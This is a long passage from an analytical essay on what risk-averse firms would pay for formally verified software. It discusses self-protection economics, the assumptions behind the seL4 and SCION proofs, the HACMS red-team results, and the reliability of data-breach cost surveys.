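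A bound for every risk-averse defender has to hold even for a utility function with such a sharp bend, though this is an extreme case and may describe nobody. There is also evidence that ordinary people dislike protection that might fail. In surveys that Wakker, Thaler and Tversky report in *Probabilistic Insurance*, people wanted more than 20% off the premium to accept a 1% chance that their insurance would not pay out, a discount that is hard to explain with any plausible utility function. The buyer of such a policy, like the buyer of an imperfect proof, can pay for protection and still suffer the loss.

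### The economics of self-protection

Economists have studied this problem since Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker's 1972 paper on insurance, which distinguished two ways of dealing with a risk besides buying a policy. Self-insurance reduces the size of a loss, as a sprinkler system does. Self-protection reduces its probability, as a stronger lock does. A proof that a program has no out-of-bounds writes is self-protection, while a good set of backups is self-insurance.

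Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion*, showed that more risk-averse people spend more on self-insurance but not always on self-protection. Self-insurance takes money from the good outcome and adds it to the bad one. Self-protection makes the bad outcome less likely, but it takes the same amount from both outcomes and leaves the loss just as large, so anyone who still suffers the loss ends up poorer than if they had spent nothing.

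*The economics of self-protection* (Peter, 2024) gives an example in which the two effects are easy to separate. Someone has 200 and faces a 65% chance of losing 100. They can pay 30 to cut that chance to 35%. The expected saving is also 30, so average wealth doesn't change. The variance, a standard measure of spread, doesn't change either, because 65% and 35% are equally far from one half. But the shape of the risk does change. Without paying, the person will probably end up with 100 but may keep 200. If they pay, they will probably end up with 170 but may be left with 70, which is less than the worst outcome without paying.

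Whether someone accepts this trade depends on a property called prudence. A person is prudent if the value of an extra dollar rises faster as they get poorer, that is, if the third derivative of their utility function is positive. Prudent people reject the trade because it would leave them with less money in the outcome where they need it most. If the third derivative is negative, people accept the trade, and if it is zero, they are indifferent.

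The logarithmic function is prudent. With it, the person in the example would pay about 27.4 to cut the risk from 65% to 35% and about 35.6 to cut it from 35% to 5%, although the expected saving is 30 in both cases.

The starting probability matters because of how it affects the spread of possible outcomes, which is widest when the probability is one half. Below one half, reducing the probability narrows the spread, which a risk-averse person likes. Crainich, Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2013), in *The Value of Risk Reduction*, express this as a correction to the risk-neutral value. For a small reduction, willingness to pay per unit of probability is approximately:

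L × [1 + (½ − p) × L × R] / [1 + ½ × p(1 − p) × L² × D]

Here R = −u″/u′ measures risk aversion and D = u‴/u′ measures prudence, both at average wealth. When the probability of a loss is below one half, risk aversion raises the value of reducing it, while prudence lowers that value. The $100 million firm, facing a 10% chance of losing $8.7 million, would pay about $90,000 for each percentage point cut from that chance, compared with $87,000 for a risk-neutral firm.

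In 2000, W. Henry Chiu identified the point that separates the two effects. As Courbage and colleagues describe his result, a risk-averse person will pay more than the expected saving if the starting probability is below a threshold that depends on the person's prudence. This helps an analyst who can interview the person, but a producer who doesn't know the customers' utility functions doesn't know their thresholds.

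Other results support this. In 1992, George Sweeney and Randolph Beard proved that no two people with different attitudes to risk can be ranked by how much they spend on self-protection. According to Peter, for any such pair, the first person will spend more on one kind of protection and the second will spend more on another. There is also some experimental support for the role of prudence, since Krieger and Mayrhofer found that more prudent people invested less in prevention, according to *Insurance decisions under nonperformance risk and ambiguity*.

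Timing can reverse the effect of prudence. Mario Menegatti studied people who pay for protection now against a loss that may come later. When the probability of loss is one half, prudent people spend more than a risk-neutral person, because protection moves money from a safe period to a risky one. The timing is similar for software, which a firm may buy years before an attack. But when payment and loss fall in different periods, eliminating a risk may be worth less than the expected loss. A firm that is short of cash this year and can't borrow may turn down a proof that would eliminate the risk, even if it is priced below the expected loss. The four results in the table assume that the payment and the loss come out of the same wealth.

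### Restoring a floor

The firm with the operating licence pays so little because a dollar matters vastly more to it in the worst outcome than in the best. A limit on that ratio is enough to bring back a floor. Suppose a dollar is worth at most K times as much to any defender in the worst outcome as in the best. The payment then costs the defender no more than d dollars at the high value, and the proof saves (p₀ − p₁)L dollars on average at no less than the low value. Therefore:

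d ≥ (p₀ − p₁)L / K

If K is 4, every defender in the class would pay at least $2.17 million to cut the risk from certainty to 0.25%. The bound is simple but crude, and most defenders would pay much more.

A sharper floor comes from a cap on absolute risk aversion, −u″/u′, at every level of wealth. Suppose no defender exceeds a cap A. When the alternative is a certain loss, the defender who would pay least is the one whose risk aversion equals A throughout, because less risk-averse people accept every gamble that this defender accepts. The floor is then:

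L − (1/A) × ln(1 + p₁(e^(AL) − 1))

A is hard to interpret by itself, so the table below lists, for each cap, what a defender exactly at that cap would pay to avoid a 50% chance of losing $1 million. A risk-neutral defender would pay $500,000.

| Payment to escape an even chance of losing $1 million | Floor for cutting a certain $8.7 million loss to 0.25% |
|---|---|
| $512,000 | $8.67 million |
| $620,000 | $5.93 million |
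| $931,000 | $0.60 million |

A producer willing to rule out very risk-averse customers can therefore get a useful floor. It can't claim the floor is independent of preferences in general, because the choice of cap changes the floor more than tenfold. The $10 million logarithmic firm also falls outside all three classes, since its absolute risk aversion grows without limit as its wealth approaches zero.

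A cap on prudence can do more and bring the floor back up to the whole expected saving. Li and Dionne (2010), in *The Impact of Prudence on Optimal Prevention Revisited*, looked for conditions under which risk-averse people spend more on protection than a risk-neutral person would. They assume that absolute prudence, −u‴/u″, falls as wealth rises. Their condition is that the probability p of the loss is below one half and that absolute prudence, at the level of wealth left after a loss, is at most:

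(1 − 2p) / (pL)

The limit is the same for everyone and depends only on the probability and the loss. Under this condition, each small reduction in probability is worth at least as much to a risk-averse person as to a risk-neutral one. If the condition holds at every step from p₀ down to p₁, after accounting for the money already paid, a risk-averse person is willing to pay at least (p₀ − p₁)L for the whole reduction.

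With logarithmic utility and a loss of $8.7 million, a firm with $100 million satisfies the condition whenever the probability of a breach is below about 46%, while a firm with $10 million satisfies it only below 6.5%. The larger firm should therefore pay at least $435,000 to reduce that probability from 10% to 5%, and it would pay about $452,000. The 2023 proposal starts from a certain breach, where the condition never holds.

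The producer could also change the contract instead of making assumptions about the customer. Peter describes a model by Liqun Liu and colleagues in which people pay for protection only if it works, as clients do when a lawyer charges a fee only for winning. Suppose the producer refunds the price f in full after any breach that causes the loss. The defender's equation becomes:

p₀ × u(w − L) + (1 − p₀) × u(w) = p₁ × u(w − L) + (1 − p₁) × u(w − f)

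Now the worst outcome is the same on both sides. Rearranging the equation and applying Jensen's inequality again gives a floor for every risk-averse defender, with no cap of any kind:

f ≥ L × (p₀ − p₁) / (1 − p₁)

The producer keeps the price with probability 1 − p₁, so at this floor its expected income equals the expected saving. If the breach was already certain, f = L for everyone. The $10 million logarithmic firm would not pay $1.3 million outright to reduce the probability of a breach from 100% to 0.25%, but it would pay $8.7 million with a refund.

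The refund moves the remaining risk from the defender to the producer, who may be unable to bear it. One missed flaw in commodity software could lead to breaches at thousands of customers in the same month, and the producer would owe them all refunds. The two sides would also have to agree on which breaches count. Still, a producer that believes its proof leaves a risk of 0.25% should find this promise fairly cheap, so a buyer could take a refusal as a sign that the producer doubts its proof.

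### Other risks and other routes

A firm with a proof that rules out a breach still faces other risks, such as a warehouse fire or the loss of its largest customer. The floor on the value of eliminating the breach still holds, provided that these risks are independent of the breach and their cost adds to the cost of the breach.

To see this, let X be the firm's gain or loss from everything else, and define a utility function v(w) as the average of u(w + X). An average of concave functions is concave, so v describes another risk-averse defender, who faces only the breach. That defender would pay at least p₀L to eliminate it. A fire can still leave the firm poorer than if it had not bought the proof, but without the proof it might have suffered both the fire and the breach. Courbage, Loubergé and Peter (2017) found that people spend more on preventing one risk when they also face a second that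 the spending cannot influence.

The case is different when there is another route to the same breach. McGuire and colleagues give the example of a lightning rod, which protects a house from fires started by lightning but not from fires started by bad wiring. In software, an attacker might copy a customer database through SQL injection or by stealing an administrator's password. If the producer proves that SQL injection is impossible, an attacker with the password can still copy the database and cause the same loss.

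When another weakness could cause the same loss, the proof lowers the probability of the loss without eliminating it. Suppose SQL injection has a 50% chance of causing an $8.7 million loss this year, and a stolen password has an independent 0.25% chance of causing the same loss. Without the password risk, a firm with $10 million and logarithmic utility would pay $6.39 million for a proof that rules out SQL injection. With the password risk, it would pay less than $1.3 million. The drop comes entirely from the password risk, which the proof doesn't cover.

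The two kinds of risk differ in whether their losses add up. If SQL injection would expose the customer database and a stolen password only the payroll, a firm could suffer both losses, so ruling out one attack would save its full cost whether or not the other succeeded. If both attacks would expose the same database, and a second theft would cost nothing extra, ruling out one would save nothing in a year when the other succeeded.

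### What this means for the 2023 proposal

The risk reduction that Gligor and colleagues propose takes the defender from a certain loss to an unlikely one, so the expected saving of $8.68 million is an upper bound, not a lower bound, on the value of verified software to risk-averse defenders.

Their slides avoid this problem by assuming that a proof reduces the probability of a breach through the verified code to zero. If that code is the only route to the loss, we don't need to know anything about defenders' preferences beyond whether they are risk-averse. Every defender would pay the full $8.7 million for the proof if the loss was otherwise certain, and every risk-averse defender would pay at least p₀ times that sum if it was not.

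In the paper's break-even calculation, attackers move on to other weaknesses, and the probability of the loss falls only to about 0.9985. The expected saving is about $13,100 a year, which is again a ceiling. The $10 million firm with logarithmic utility would pay about $4,000. If a producer charged every customer the expected saving, its more risk-averse customers might refuse to buy.

The SCION plan adds up the recovery costs of several breaches, which the theory allows under certain conditions. If verification eliminates several losses completely, a risk-averse defender would pay at least the sum of their expected costs, even if the losses tend to happen together, because Jensen's inequality applies to the total loss just as it does to a single one. This requires any remaining risks to be independent of that total and to add to it. In the earlier example of ten breaches at $2.9 million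 each, the defender would pay at least $29 million if all ten were certain without the proof, or at least $2.9 million if each had a 10% chance.

So the kind of floor that Gligor and colleagues want exists, but only for losses that the proof eliminates completely. The same verified component could have a floor in a system where it guards the only way into a database, but none in a system with a second way in. To use the floor, the producer therefore has to know something about the rest of the customer's system.

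### Firms that should not fear risk

An investor who owns small stakes in many large companies hardly notices a loss at one of them, and would want each company to choose whatever is best on average. If managers act for such investors, they should be risk-neutral, and Lampson's rule is the right one for their companies. Every company facing the same probabilities and costs would then pay exactly (p₀ − p₁)L, so the producer would need no bounds.

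Diversification greatly reduces how much risk aversion adds to the value of removing a risk. An investor with $1 million spread equally over 200 firms, each worth $10 million, loses $4,350 if a breach costs one of the firms $8.7 million. If the investor has logarithmic utility, eliminating a 50% chance of that breach is worth $2,177 to them, compared with their expected saving of $2,175. A sole owner with the same utility function and all their wealth in the $10 million firm would pay 47% more than their expected saving to eliminate the same risk.

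The argument is strong for large listed companies, but it depends on breaches at different firms being mostly independent. That is doubtful when many firms run the same commodity software, because a flaw in it exposes them all at once. An investor who owns 200 such firms still has a concentrated risk.

Bankruptcy is another reason for a firm to care about risk when its shareholders don't. A firm that can't pay its debts loses money on lawyers, hurried sales and departing customers, on top of the original damage. But these costs may have little effect on what the firm would pay to remove a risk. Suppose the $10 million firm has risk-neutral owners and would lose a further $5 million if its wealth fell below $1 million. That will happen if it pays a high price for a proof and then suffers a breach. The chance of this is only 0.25%, so its willingness to pay falls by $12,500, from $8.678 million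 to about $8.666 million. Bankruptcy costs of an ordinary size do not make a firm behave like the one with the operating licence.

Limited liability, which protects shareholders from losing more than they invested, can matter more and works in the other direction. If a firm worth $5 million has a 10% chance of an $8.7 million loss, the expected loss is $870,000, but shareholders bear only $500,000 of it, and creditors and customers bear the rest. Managers who act only for the shareholders would pay at most $500,000 to eliminate the risk, well below the floor for risk-averse defenders.

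The managers also have interests of their own. A head of security has only one job and can't spread the risk of losing it over 200 firms. If a breach would end that person's career, they may want to spend far more on prevention than the shareholders would like. They may also hesitate to recommend an expensive proof that leaves some risk, because a breach after the purchase would look worse than a breach without it. A chief executive whose bonus depends on this year's profit may prefer to save the money and hope that any breach happens under a successor.

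For a producer selling to large, widely held companies, the expected saving is a sensible estimate of what the average customer should pay, though some managers will pay less for reasons that have nothing to do with the software. Small private firms are further from risk-neutral because their owners often have most of their wealth in the business. Whether testing eliminates a loss or only makes it rare could decide whether these customers buy.

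## What it means for a system to withstand a class of attacks

We can put a lower bound on what every risk-averse defender would pay for a proof only if the proof eliminates a loss. In the slides for their 2023 Stockholm talk, Gligor and colleagues assume that a proof reduces the probability of a breach through the proven code to zero. The record of verified systems largely supports this assumption. The remaining risk comes from everything around that code and from attackers who find another way to cause the same loss.

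### What a proof covers

A proof shows that a model of a program has certain properties under certain assumptions. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) argues that attackers can exploit gaps in the model, the properties, or the assumptions.

The properties may leave out a requirement that people notice only once its absence causes harm. Böhme's example is a cropping tool once found on Android phones, which hid the unwanted part of a picture but left the data in the file. Someone who cropped the number out of a photo of a credit card and shared the result was sharing the number too. If the designers had never specified that cropping deletes data, a proof that the tool met its specification would not have helped.

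The model may also leave something out, because nobody can describe a real processor completely. An assumption that holds in the laboratory may also fail where the customer runs the software. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) gives the example of a carefully checked cryptographic library inside a service that manages its keys badly. The library works correctly, but an attacker who gets the keys can still read the data.

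So the zero is conditional on the assumptions: if they hold, no attack can violate the proven property. The defender's actual risk includes the chance that an assumption is false and an attacker exploits it, which the proof does not quantify.

### The assumptions behind seL4 and SCION

seL4 is a microkernel, a small operating-system core that keeps the programs running on top of it apart. Its developers have proved that its C code does exactly what its specification describes. In suitable configurations they have also proved that no program can change or read another's data without permission. The project lists what these proofs take for granted in *What the Proofs Assume*:

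| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of hand-written ARM assembly code are correct | A mistake in the code that enters or leaves the kernel |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code work | The kernel starts in a state that the proof doesn't cover |
| The hardware behaves as the model predicts | Someone tampers with a chip, or a cosmic ray changes the memory |
| Devices with direct access to memory behave | A faulty device overwrites the kernel |
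| The model includes every channel that could leak information | A program works out a secret from small differences in timing |

The last assumption matters only for the proof about reading data, and researchers have shown that it is false. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and running them early. The Spectre attack uses the resulting timing differences to work out secrets. Böhme describes Spectre as violating seL4's confidentiality guarantee, whereas seL4 explains that the theorem holds only for channels in the model, which exclude timing. The theorem is still true, but it would not have prevented a customer's keys from leaking this way.

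The customer is responsible for meeting some of the assumptions. If two components are supposed to be isolated, whoever sets up the system must not give either of them write access to the other. A customer who adds a device with direct memory access needs a verified driver for it. Two customers can therefore get different protection from the same proven kernel.

On some processors, seL4's proofs extend to the machine code, so its users don't have to trust the compiler, but users of the SCION router do. The router's proofs also rely on 2,600 lines describing how outside libraries behave, which is more than half the length of the router. The researchers wrote these descriptions but did not check them against the libraries. The model treats cryptography as perfect, and the researchers translated part of the specification by hand from one tool's language to another's.

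*Protocols to Code* also doesn't prove that packets arrive. An attacker who floods a link until nothing gets through violates none of the proven properties, though the defender may lose a day's business. The verified router also works alongside many unverified components. According to the project slides *verifiedSCION Verified Secure Routing* (2024), the router accounts for 4,700 of the 35,000 lines in SCION's implementation.

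### Where verified systems fail

The best evidence on how much these gaps matter comes from Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that store data on several servers and have proofs that the servers stay consistent. The researchers read the code and specifications, and tested the systems with tools that caused faults such as duplicated network packets and interrupted disk writes. Their search lasted more than eight months and specifically included bugs in the proven protocols.

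They found 16 bugs, none of them in those protocols:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proven part to the network and disk | 11 | A client could hide a second command inside a request |
| Specification | 2 | The proof still passed after the researchers disabled the check for duplicate requests |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported false programs as verified when the prover crashed |

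The hidden command belongs to the same family of attacks as SQL injection, and a proof of the protocol did not prevent it. The build-tool bug is more worrying because it could make a proof worthless without anyone noticing. One of the systems came with incompatible files that made the prover crash, and that crash was enough to trigger the bug.

Most of the bugs were in connecting code and auxiliary tools, which typically amounted to only a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues built tests aimed at these parts that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Testing is therefore useful even to a buyer who already has a proof, because it can check the proof's assumptions.

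Three research prototypes are a small sample, and the search may have missed bugs, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. The seL4 project reports no functional defects in its verified code since it completed the main proof in 2009. Over the same period, it found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code. The project is reporting on its own product, but outside researchers found a similar pattern in CompCert, a verified compiler. According to the National Academies, they tested compilers with random programs and found hundreds of bugs in mainstream compilers but only a handful in CompCert, all in a part without a proof.

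This is a good reason to treat the risk inside the proven code as almost zero, but not the risk of the component as customers use it, with its connecting code, settings and hardware.

### Attacks on a verified helicopter

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had professional attackers test verified software in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. The programme's main vehicles were a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself.

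Kathleen Fisher, the programme's founding manager, describes the tests in *DARPA's HACMS Program*. The attackers tried to take over the vehicles at the start and again after each of three 18-month phases. They had the source code and documentation and sat in on design meetings. In the first test they easily took control of both vehicles. In the later tests they failed to disrupt the re-engineered vehicles, even when they could run their own programs with full privileges in the part of the computer that handled the camera.

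According to DARPA's *HACMS*, researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. Attackers had six weeks to break into the Little Bird helicopter from outside. When they failed, DARPA let them start inside the camera partition, but they could not get out of it. In February 2017 they attacked the helicopter during a flight with people on board. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick compromised some subsystems, but the aircraft kept flying safely.

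The result is impressive, but it can't show how much the proofs contributed, because the engineers had also divided the software into partitions and rewritten much of it. The original helicopter had also been built for safety rather than security. Isolating the effect of the proofs would require a third version with the new design but no proofs. Three later rounds are also a small sample. A team with a 50% chance of success in each round would fail all three one time in eight.

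The exercise also had limits. In the quadcopter design, *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* excludes radio jamming and attempts to overwhelm the link to the ground station, and assumes that the cryptography is sound. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) adds that HACMS didn't address commands that look harmless but cause a failure. This gap matters because, according to Fisher, one of the proven properties was that the vehicle would act on any authenticated message it received. If someone at a genuine ground station sent a harmful command, the proof wouldn't protect the vehicle and might even guarantee that it acted on the command.

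### Counting the flaws a design would have stopped

Under the SCION plan, an analyst measures protection using past flaws in an ordinary system. For each flaw, the analyst checks whether it could have occurred in the new design and, if so, whether it would have done less damage.

Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018) asked this about critical vulnerabilities in Linux, with a microkernel as the alternative. In Linux, device drivers and file systems run with the kernel's full privileges, so a flaw in one driver can give an attacker control of the whole machine. A microkernel runs them as separate programs, so the same flaw may give the attacker control of only that driver. The analyst has to imagine how engineers would have built each part of the alternative system, so the result depends partly on judgement. A producer that moves gradually to a memory-safe language, as Google has with Android, can instead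 compare real flaws before and after the change, though other improvements made in the same years may explain part of the difference.

Data from Fonseca and colleagues show how much such a count depends on what the producer verifies. They collected 555 confirmed bugs, reported over one year, from four unverified systems that do similar work to the three verified ones. Only 12 were in the protocols, so a perfect proof of the protocols would have prevented about 2%. A perfect proof of the code that stores data on each server would have prevented up to 230, or 41%. Most of these bugs were probably useless to attackers, so the percentages describe reliability better than security. But a producer who verifies the most mathematically interesting component may leave most of the bugs in place.

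A count also depends on how hard people have looked. Suppose people publish 3,000 new flaws in one month and, with better tools, 15,000 in the same month a year later. A design that would have stopped a tenth of each month's flaws gets credit for 300 in the first month and 1,500 in the second, although its protection hasn't changed. Popular products attract more searchers, so a rarely studied product may have few known flaws because it is secure or because few people have looked.

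The count also ignores flaws that the new design introduces. The most serious known flaw in SCION's design let a sender make up any path, and it arose because SCION lets senders choose paths. The researchers found and fixed it before anyone is known to have exploited it, but an analyst who reviewed only the internet's past flaws would have missed it. A useful count would subtract the flaws that the new design adds from those it stops, but nobody knows how many flaws a system adds when few people have attacked it.

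### A limit based on unfinished proofs

In *Security Benchmarking using Partial Verification* (2008), Hart, Chechik and Lie objected to judging software by how many vulnerabilities people have reported, because this treats a program as safe until someone breaks it. They wanted a measure that doesn't depend on someone finding a flaw, and preferred to treat software as "guilty until proven innocent".

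The method takes one property at a time, such as never writing past the end of an array. A tool inserts a check before every operation that might violate the property, and the program halts if a check fails. Other tools then try to prove that each check can never fail. Violations could occur only where a check remains unproven, so the number of unproven checks is an upper limit on the number of places where the program could violate the property. If that number reaches zero and the tools are sound, the program is free of that class of weakness.

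Attempts at proof often succeed only in part. Hart and colleagues cite a project that proved 80% of the array checks in a piece of NASA flight software, and another that tested 26 device drivers against 64 rules and proved 93% of the combinations.

A producer could cheat, however. Suppose a program writes to two arrays in two places, with an unproven check at each. If the producer moves both writes into one shared function, the program has one unproven check instead of two and is no safer. Dividing the number of checks by the length of the program would make things worse, because the producer could improve the score by adding useless lines. Hart and colleagues offer four alternatives, each with a drawback:

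| Measure | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Count the unproven checks and ban cheating | Inspectors have to decide what counts as cheating |
| Weight each check by the number of paths through the program that lead to it | The score grows so fast with size that customers can't compare products |
| Count the blocks of code that can lead to an unproven check | Proving another check may not improve the score |
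| Compare running times with and without the unproven checks | It needs a standard workload for each kind of product |

Such a score would help estimate the number of weaknesses in a product, the least reliable figure in the 2023 break-even calculation. Gligor and colleagues estimated it from a survey about other products. The number of unproven checks comes from the product itself and is a true upper limit for the class it covers, though it may be a very loose one. A program with 10,000 array checks, 80% of them proven, would have a limit of 2,000 even if every array operation was safe. The producer would also need a separate count for each class of weakness, and the method suits some classes much better than others.

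The running-time measure also suggests a ceiling on value. A producer can ship the program with its unproven checks left in, so that it halts before it violates the property. If this makes the program 10% slower and a defender spends $1 million a year on servers, the protection costs about $100,000 a year. Whatever their attitude to risk, a defender who didn't mind halts would pay no more than that for a proof that ruled out the same violations. The ceiling may not apply to a payment system or a helicopter, where a halt could be as bad as a breach.

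None of these scores is a probability of a breach. Hart and colleagues leave out how easy a flaw is to exploit and what happens if someone exploits it. A program can score worse than one with more real flaws just because its code is harder to prove.

### Attackers who try something else

The break-even calculation assumes that removing b of t weaknesses lowers the probability of a breach by b/(t − b). For an attacker who picks one weakness at random and gives up if it fails, the correct reduction is b/t. The two are almost equal when b is small relative to t. But if the producer removes 50 of 100 weaknesses, the paper's formula gives a reduction of 100% even though 50 remain.

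The assumption that attackers give up matters much more. Take the paper's figures of 1,994 weaknesses and three removed, and suppose that an attacker who tries any of the others gets in. An attacker with one attempt fails 0.15% of the time. An attacker with two attempts fails only if both hit removed weaknesses, which happens about 1.5 times in a million:

3/1,994 × 2/1,993 ≈ 0.0000015

With one attempt per attacker, the producer breaks even with 332 firms over two years. With two attempts, it needs about 66,000 firms over ten years to break even, which is at or beyond the size of the market Gligor and colleagues have in mind. Trying again is ordinary behavior for an attacker, so the formula is a poor guide to what random attackers would do.

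Real attackers don't choose at random either, which can help the producer. They prefer weaknesses that they know about and can exploit cheaply. Let a be the share of breaches that would have come through the verified components, and r the share of those in which the attacker finds another way to cause the same loss. The proofs then prevent this share of all breaches:

a × (1 − r)

If half of all breaches would have come through three heavily attacked components, and 99 in 100 of those attackers found another way in, the proofs would still prevent 0.5% of breaches. That is more than three times what the producer needs in the market of 332 firms. The defender needs far more, because for the proofs to lower the probability of a breach from 1 to the limit of 0.0025, every breach would have to come through the verified components and at most one attacker in 400 could find another way in.

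The share r depends on what attackers want. Criminals who scan the internet for one known flaw may move on to a firm that uses different software. The verified product's users then save the full cost, although some of it falls on others. A state agency that wants one company's designs will keep looking for another way into that company. Gligor and colleagues cite no measurements of how often attackers switch, and any such measurement might not stay accurate, since a tool that makes it easier to find new flaws also makes it easier to switch.

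A producer can limit switching by choosing what to verify. In the HACMS quadcopter, every message to the flight computer had to pass through one small component that checked whether the message was genuine. An attacker with full control of the camera software could try any number of flaws there and still be unable to steer the quadcopter. The camera software may have had hundreds of flaws, but the engineers made them harmless to the flight without removing any. The formula leaves out this benefit because it counts weaknesses across the whole product. Counting the routes that lead to a given loss would be better.

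### How much depends on the system alone

A proof can therefore eliminate a particular loss if every route to that loss passes through proven code and the proof's assumptions hold. Engineers can check the first condition, which depends mostly on the system. The second also depends on the customer, who chooses the hardware, the settings and the other software on the machine.

Even a well-run system has some chance of a failed assumption, and any such chance removes the floor that would otherwise hold for every risk-averse defender. The practical effect depends on how large the chance is. The firm with the operating licence might pay only $3,470 to cut a certain $8.7 million loss to a 0.25% chance, but it would pay about $4.35 million if the remaining chance were one in a million. For defenders whose risk aversion has a cap, the floor approaches the full value of the loss as the remaining chance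 approaches zero. A producer with a narrow, well-tested set of assumptions can therefore get close to a bound that doesn't depend on preferences, but it has to estimate the remaining chance from experience.

The probability of the loss without the proof depends on attackers as well as on the software. Two identical routers can have the same proof and the same past flaws, but if one serves a bank and the other a village library, the bank's proof will probably prevent far more damage. If nobody would ever have attacked the library's router, its proof prevents no breaches. So a value that depends only on the software "and attacks they withstand", as Gligor and colleagues put it, is possible only if the description of the attacks includes how often they would otherwise have succeeded.

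## Putting a price on the breaches avoided

An analyst who knew exactly which breaches a proof would prevent would still have to estimate the cost of each. Gligor and colleagues use the industry averages of $4.24 million and $2.9 million, and treat the smaller figure as a cautious choice. Both come from an annual survey that the Ponemon Institute carries out and IBM publishes.

### How the survey works

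IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) is based on 3,470 interviews with people at 600 organisations that had recently suffered a breach. Interviewees marked each kind of cost on a number line instead of stating an exact amount, which protected confidentiality and made more organisations willing to take part. The costs fall into four groups: detecting and investigating the breach, notifying people, helping victims and paying fines, and losing business.

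In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2021*, the edition behind the proposal's figures, lost business was the largest category of cost, at $1.59 million or 38% of the average total for a breach. Gligor and colleagues call the whole total a recovery cost, although this part is an estimate of the sales and customers that firms lost.

| | 2021 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 537 | 602 |
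| Average cost worldwide | $4.24 million | $4.99 million |
| Average cost in the United States | $9.05 million | $11.5 million |
| Average with extensive security automation | $2.90 million | $3.06 million to $4.99 million |

The worldwide average for 2026 is from IBM (2026), and the American one is from SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The range in the last row is an inference. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average cost for extensive users of AI and automation $1.93 million below the average for organisations that use none. If the average for partial users falls between those two, so does the overall average, which means extensive users paid at least $3.06 million on average.

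The $2.9 million is the average for one group of firms. The same edition gives lower averages for seven of its 17 countries and regions, down to $1.08 million in Brazil, and for public-sector organisations, at $1.93 million. The firms in the $2.9 million group had also already paid for their automation, and firms without any lost $6.71 million on average. The $2.9 million may well be too low for the American firms in the proposal's example.

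IBM acknowledges that the survey's researchers didn't choose the organisations by a scientific method, so nobody can calculate a margin of error. It also believes that organisations with mature security programmes are over-represented. The average leaves out very small and very large breaches, and the 2025 edition covers only those that compromised between 2,960 and 113,620 records. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* adds that IBM sells the kinds of product that the findings favour, which is a reason for care but doesn't make the data wrong.

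The SCION plan has a further difficulty because the survey counts only events that put confidential records at risk. An attack on internet routing that takes a bank offline for a day may expose no records. The survey has no figure for that loss, and there is no good reason to assume it is similar to the cost of a stolen database.

### Ten invented breaches

Suppose ten firms each suffer a breach, with these costs:

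$40,000, $60,000, $90,000, $120,000, $150,000, $200,000, $300,000, $540,000, $1.5 million and $26 million

The average loss is $2.9 million, but nine of the ten firms lost less than that, and the median is $175,000. Without the largest breach, the average would be about $333,000. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if rare, enormous values account for much of the total, as they do here.

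In a 2016 paper based on a database of about 12,000 cyber incidents, Sasha Romanosky of the RAND Corporation found that a typical incident cost the firm less than $200,000, or about 0.4% of its annual revenue. For data breaches, the average cost was almost $6 million and the median was about $170,000.

Heavy tails also make surveys fragile. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research pointed out in 2011 that errors in reported losses don't cancel out, because people can't report a loss below zero but can overstate one by any amount. In a survey of 1,000 people, a single false claim of $50,000 adds $10 billion to the estimated losses of a population of 200 million. IBM's survey excludes the largest breaches, which helps, but if one of its 602 organisations overstated its loss by $60 million, the average would still rise by about $100,000.

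Insurance claims are probably better evidence, because an insurer has a reason to check a loss before paying for it. Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks* (2026) reports that the average claim to the insurer At-Bay reached a record $221,000, based on more than 100,000 policy years of data. At Chubb, a larger insurer, the average claim in 2025 was about $759,000 for mid-sized firms and $142,000 for small ones, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

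These figures are far below IBM's, partly because they measure something different. A claim may leave out the firm's deductible, losses above the policy's limit, and business lost when customers leave for good. Many claims are also for fraud and other incidents that IBM would not count. Still, the figures suggest that $2.9 million is far more than a small firm should expect to lose.

Claims also show roughly how often breaches happen. IBM's survey can't be used for this because it includes only organisations that suffered a breach. Chubb received about 10 claims per 100 policies from its large customers in 2025. Firms don't claim for every breach, but that rate is still far below the three expensive breaches a year that the proposal assumes.

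### Minimum, low quantile or average

The proposal did not need to use the median, because the average loss can be a valid floor on what firms would pay to avoid a breach. Suppose each of the ten firms was equally likely to suffer any of the ten losses. Before the breach, each had a one-in-ten chance of losing $26 million and an expected loss of $2.9 million, the average of the ten losses. By Jensen's inequality, every risk-averse firm would have paid at least that average to avoid a breach that was otherwise certain, even though nine of the firms turned out to lose less.

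At the other extreme, each firm might know its own loss in advance, perhaps because the $26 million loss is a large bank's and the $40,000 loss is a dentist's. The dentist would not pay $2.9 million, however cautious they were. The table shows how much spending each loss would justify if the breach were certain and a proof would prevent it.

| Figure | If all firms face the same ten possible losses | If each firm knows its own loss |
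|---|---|---|
| Minimum, $40,000 | Everyone would pay at least $40,000 | Everyone would pay at least $40,000 |
| Low quantile, $60,000, which nine in ten losses reach | Every risk-averse firm would pay at least $54,000 | Nine firms in ten would pay at least $60,000 |
| Average, $2.9 million | Every risk-averse firm would pay at least $2.9 million | The ten firms together would pay $29 million |

The minimum loss supports the strongest claim about preferences, because even a risk-seeking firm would pay $40,000 to avoid losing at least that much. It's also the hardest figure to establish, since the next firm breached might lose less than any firm in the sample.

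The average is the right figure for adding up a proof's value across a market, but it can mislead a producer who has to set one price. If each firm knows its own loss, a producer that charges the average of $2.9 million sells to only one of the ten firms and takes in $2.9 million, although the proof is worth $29 million to all ten together.

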